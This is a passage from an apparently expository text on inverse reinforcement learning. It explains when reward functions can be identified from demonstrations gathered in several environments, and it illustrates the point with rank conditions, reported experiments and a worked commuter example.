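where f₁ and f₂ now stand for the shaping functions that separate the two rewards. The left-hand side does not depend on the action, so γ₁f₁ − γ₂f₂ must have the same average over next states under every action. Rolland and colleagues point out that the reward is therefore determined up to a constant under the same condition as a state-only reward with one expert.

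Some problems always meet this condition. Cao and colleagues study an expert who controls a one-dimensional state with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a quadratic reward. Observing the expert's behavior under any two different discount factors determines the reward up to a constant, as long as the expert's action shifts the average next state. This is hard to apply in practice because the observer must know both discount factors, and people's choices rarely reveal them.

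### Tests with exact policies

Cao and colleagues tested the idea on a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions. They gave the learner the expert's exact policy at a discount factor of 0.95, so there was no sampling error, and fitted the reward from six random starts. The fitted policies matched the expert's almost perfectly, but the rewards were wrong. They then added the exact policy of an expert with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.25. From the same six starts, the learner consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant. The remaining errors, which they attribute to the optimiser, were about a tenth as large as before.

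Rolland and colleagues checked their condition on 100 pairs of random environments, each with 18 states and 5 actions. All the pairs had the required rank of 2 × 18 − 1 = 35. Random environments are an easy case because their transitions share no structure.

The condition still held in a more realistic grid with 100 cells, where the expert's moves went astray with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. It also held when only the discount factor differed. In both cases the recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant.

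### Fifty trips on each pair of roads

With real demonstrations, the observer has to estimate both log-odds. Suppose they record 50 trips on the original roads and 50 after the swap. Each estimated log-odds has a variance of 9.52/50, or 0.19. The estimate of θ₁ is half the sum of the two, and the estimate of θ₂ is half their difference. Each weight therefore has a variance of 0.095, and the expected squared error summed over both weights is 0.19.

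With 10,000 trips on the original roads alone, the error was 2.0005. Splitting just 100 trips between two environments reduces it to about a tenth of that, 0.19. This figure is approximate because each half of the record contains only about six right turns, and the true error would probably be somewhat larger.

An observer who already has the 10,000 trips can keep them and add 50 trips on the swapped roads, which would cut the expected squared error from 2.0005 to about 0.096. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the 50 new trips, so further trips would also be most useful on the swapped roads.

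### A second environment that barely differs

A rank condition can hold even when estimating the weights would take a large number of demonstrations. Suppose that in the second environment the left road still reaches the park on 90% of mornings and otherwise ends somewhere the commuter neither likes nor dislikes. Her log-odds there are θ₁ + 0.9θ₂. The rank is again 8, so the two environments together determine both weights.

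But the two log-odds differ by only 0.1θ₂. The observer finds θ₂ by multiplying their difference by ten, which multiplies its variance by a hundred. If half of n trips come from each environment, θ₂ has a variance of 3,810/n and θ₁ a variance of about 3,450/n. The total is about 7,260/n, so the observer needs about 38,000 trips to reach the error of 0.19 that 100 trips gave with the full swap.

The next table varies the second environment. Half the trips always come from the original roads, and the true weights are (2, 0).

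| Second environment | Log-odds of going left | Expected squared error | Trips for an error of 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right road leads to the park | θ₁ − θ₂ | 19.05/n | 100 |
| Neither road leads to the park | θ₁ | 57.1/n | 300 |
| Left road reaches the park on 50% of mornings | θ₁ + 0.5θ₂ | 248/n | 1,300 |
| Left road reaches it on 90% | θ₁ + 0.9θ₂ | 7,260/n | 38,100 |
| Left road reaches it on 99% | θ₁ + 0.99θ₂ | 758,000/n | 3.98 million |
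| Left road always reaches it | θ₁ + θ₂ | 2 + 4.76/n | No number is enough |

In the 90% row, ambiguity has become estimation variance. More demonstrations now reduce the error, but slowly. At 100 trips the expected squared error is 73, compared with about 2 for the smallest-norm estimate from the original roads alone, and the two-environment estimate takes about 3,600 trips to do better. A penalty on large weights would prevent errors as big as 73, but only by pulling the estimate back towards the smallest-norm answer, so the penalty would again determine the reward.

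Cao and colleagues give a general warning of this kind. They note that the stability of the recovered reward depends on the ratio of the largest singular value of the equations to the second smallest. (The smallest is always zero, because of the constant.) Rolland and colleagues add a safeguard for estimated transition probabilities. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, the rank condition certainly holds when the second smallest singular value exceeds

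ε √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂)

With four actions and discount factors of 0.9, this threshold is about 2.5ε. If the value is smaller, the condition may still hold, but the analyst cannot rely on it.

### Angles between environments

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures how much two environments differ by the principal angles between their sets of unidentified directions. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one set and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest among directions perpendicular to the first pair. When the reward may be any function of state and action, the first angle is zero, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the expert's behavior in any environment. The second angle is small when some other change to the reward is also unidentified, or nearly so,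 in both environments. The paper proves that this second angle controls how badly a reward learned from two experts can transfer, with a larger angle giving better transfer.

The commuter's class excludes constants, so there is only one angle. It is 90 degrees between the original and swapped roads, and 3 degrees between the original roads and those that reach the park 90% of the time.

For transfer, two environments that supply demonstrations should have a large second angle between them. The largest angle between an environment that supplies demonstrations and the one where the reward will be used should be small. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses both facts and tests its method on sets of environments built to have chosen angles between them.

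### Transfer before everything is known

The observer may not need to determine the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with two environments gives optimal behaviour in a third exactly when an expert in the third would reveal nothing new about the reward. This means that any change to the reward that leaves the expert's behaviour the same in the first two environments must also leave it the same in the third. They express this as another rank condition, which an analyst can check before collecting any demonstrations in the third.

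Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid where wind pushes the expert around. The expert can't control the wind, so the demonstrations leave part of the reward undetermined. Adding experts who faced different wind distributions reduced the ambiguity until there were four, and more experts didn't reduce it further. A reward learned from the four gave the optimal policy under a new wind distribution. The researchers conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on how many directions the wind can blow in.

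The second example is a standard model of a firm's investment decisions. Its state combines 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of productivity, and productivity changes randomly whatever the firm does. Two versions of the model, with productivity volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04, gave a rank of 552. Full identification needs 799, so 247 directions remained unidentified besides the constant. Yet the transfer condition held for a third version with a volatility of 0.6, so the firm's behaviour there was predictable.

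Restricting the reward class removed the remaining ambiguity. The true reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment. When the class contained only weighted sums of these three features, the rank was 803 (2 × 400 + 3), so the two firms' choices determined all three weights exactly. This relies on choosing the right features, but in an investment model there are accounting reasons for choosing these.

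Rolland and colleagues prove a more general form of transfer for discount factors. Two experts with different discount factors in the same environment are enough to predict behaviour there at any third discount factor, if one action's transition matrix commutes with all the others. Two actions' matrices commute when applying the actions in either order gives the same probabilities. They also construct a two-action example where the matrices do not commute and the prediction can fail.

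### Choosing the environments

An experimenter who controls the environment can do much better than wait for a useful difference. Amin and Singh quantify the improvement for a strictly optimal expert whose reward depends only on the state. Such an expert reveals little in each environment. For example, a strictly optimal commuter who goes left both before and after the swap shows only that θ₁ + θ₂ and θ₁ − θ₂ are positive, or zero if she is indifferent, so the compatible weights still fill a quarter of the plane.

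Their method needs full control of the transitions and works in two stages:

1. Find the best and worst states. Pair up the candidates and let the expert choose, in each pair, between staying put and moving to the other state. One environment can test every pair at once, so each environment halves the list of candidates.
2. Place every other state on a scale between those two. In each state, offer a choice between staying there for good and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. Adjust α by binary search until the expert is nearly indifferent.

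The second stage also tests all states at once, so the number of environments grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the required accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough.

An experimenter can't control a real commuter's environment this fully, so Amin and Singh also consider one who must choose environments from a fixed list. At each step, their greedy algorithm picks the environment guaranteed to remove the largest volume of compatible rewards, and the experimenter observes the expert there. To remove nearly as much volume as the best possible strategy, the algorithm needs only a logarithmic factor more environments.

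They tested it on a simulated 10 × 10 maze whose walls the experimenter could move. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The table gives the largest error in any cell's reward, averaged over 20 simulations in which the learner saw the expert's full policy.

| How the experimenter chose mazes | Mazes observed | Largest reward error |
|---|---|---|
| Best single maze and penalty | 1 | Above 5 |
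| Best random method | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy algorithm | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy algorithm | 25 | 0.27 |

When mazes were chosen at random, the error had stopped falling by the end, probably because new mazes resembled earlier ones. The volume criterion has a weakness, since a set of rewards can have a tiny volume and still be long in one direction. An experimenter who cares about a particular use should check how much the remaining rewards differ in ways that affect that use.

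### Changing the task instead of the roads

An easier experiment leaves the environment unchanged and adds a known reward, such as a toll. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a person whose own reward stays the same over many tasks while each task adds its own known reward. If the learner can choose the tasks, it needs only about log(1/ε) demonstrations to estimate the person's own reward to within ε, however many states there are. In their construction, the person can either stay in the current state or move to a reference state worth zero. The learner varies the known reward for staying and uses binary search to narrow down the person's own reward for all states at once. With rewards between −1 and 1, about eight demonstrations give an accuracy of 0.01.

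This works because the environment lets the person choose each state separately, which the commuter's roads do not. If she were strictly optimal, varying a toll on the left road would show that she stops using it once the toll exceeds 2. That measures θ₁ + θ₂, and no toll would reveal more, because she cannot take the left road without also getting the park. Amin and colleagues express this limit as a score called spread, which measures how much the features collected by different policies vary in the direction where they vary least. Going left collects one unit of each feature and going right collects none, so the spread is zero.

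Often the learner cannot choose the tasks. For that case, Amin and colleagues let the learner act on the person's behalf and receive a demonstration only after a serious mistake. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of possible reward weights and acts as if the weights at its centre were correct, and each mistake cuts the ellipsoid through the centre. With d weights between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of ε, the learner makes at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε) mistakes, which is 48 for two weights and a tolerance of 0.1. This limit does not guarantee that the learner identifies the reward. If every task is the same, the learner can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes, without ever finding out which reward was right.

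### Opponents as environments

In a game, each player is part of the other's environment. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study a leader who commits to a policy and a soft-optimal follower who responds to it. Their motivating example is a ranger patrol and a poacher.

Suppose the poacher chooses between a northern and a southern site, and rangers patrol only the north, on 30% of days. The poacher's log-odds of going north depend on g − 0.3c, where g is the extra game there and c is the cost of meeting a patrol. Years of records at the same patrol rate would determine g − 0.3c, but not g or c separately. The rangers need both g and c to predict what would happen if they patrolled on 60% of days.

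Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, whichever single policy the leader keeps to, no algorithm can guarantee a loss below a certain positive amount with probability above one half, however many responses it observes. The loss is how much worse the leader does by planning with the learned reward, so the ambiguity affects the leader's decisions as well as the reward weights.

Their remedy is for the leader to choose policies that make the follower's responses informative about its reward. After K interactions, the loss is at most proportional to d/√K, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features in the follower's reward. They also prove that, in the hardest games, no adaptive method can make the loss shrink faster than 1/√K. More data could not reduce the loss before, but when the leader varies its policy, the loss roughly halves with four times as many interactions.

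### What no set of environments reveals

Some ambiguity remains whatever environments the demonstrations come from. One kind is a constant added to the reward at every step, which is harmless if every run has the same length or continues forever. If an agent can end the task early, the constant matters because longer runs collect it more often.

The second is the scale of the reward when the observer does not know the temperature. If the commuter's weights and temperature both double, every probability stays the same, whatever the roads. For a strictly optimal expert, Amin and Singh treat both the constant and the scale as a choice of units, because neither affects behaviour in any environment.

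Known payments can determine the scale. If a toll of 1 unit lowers the commuter's log-odds from 2 to 1.5, her temperature must be 2 and her weights must sum to 4. For the same reason, only the constant remains undetermined in the repeated tasks that Amin and colleagues study, where each task comes with a known reward.

The demonstrations also do not reveal rewards for things the expert never influences, such as the weather, or rewards in states that it cannot reach in any of the environments.

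### The expert has to stay the same

All these results assume that the reward is the same in every environment. Suppose the commuter's weights are (2, 0) on the original roads, but by the time of the swap, roadworks have made the left road less pleasant and her weights are (1, 0). Her log-odds are 2 before the swap and 1 after it. The observer solves θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 and θ₁ − θ₂ = 1 and gets (1.5, 0.5). These weights fit both records perfectly but wrongly imply that she likes parks. More trips in either environment would make the observer more confident in these wrong weights.

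Similar environments magnify this mistake, just as they magnify sampling error. Suppose her liking for the left road falls by 0.1, from 2 to 1.9. With the full swap, the estimate becomes (1.95, 0.05), which is close enough for most purposes. With the second environment where the left road reaches the park 90% of the time, the estimate becomes (1, 1). Its squared error from her original weights is 2, as large as the ambiguity the second environment was meant to remove.

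The expert must also know that the environment has changed. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one expert in an environment that varies over time, provided the expert adapts. A commuter with weights (0, 2) who has not noticed the swap would keep taking the left road on 88.1% of mornings. The observer would conclude that her weights are (2, 0), with a squared error of 8, even though she is looking for the park. It is safer to discard the first weeks after a change, or at least to check whether her choices are still drifting.

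In larger problems, the observer can check these assumptions, because two environments usually give more equations than unknowns. With 100 states and 4 actions, two policies contain 600 independent probabilities, while the reward has 399 free values apart from the constant. A single reward can therefore explain both policies only if they satisfy 201 further conditions, and clear violations would show that the reward changed or that the model of the expert is wrong. The commuter's two log-odds are just enough to determine her two weights, so the observer needs a third environment to check the assumptions. If the city then closes the park, the estimate (1.5, 0.5) predicts that she goes left on 81.8% of mornings, whereas with her actual weights of (1, 0) she would go left on 73.1%.
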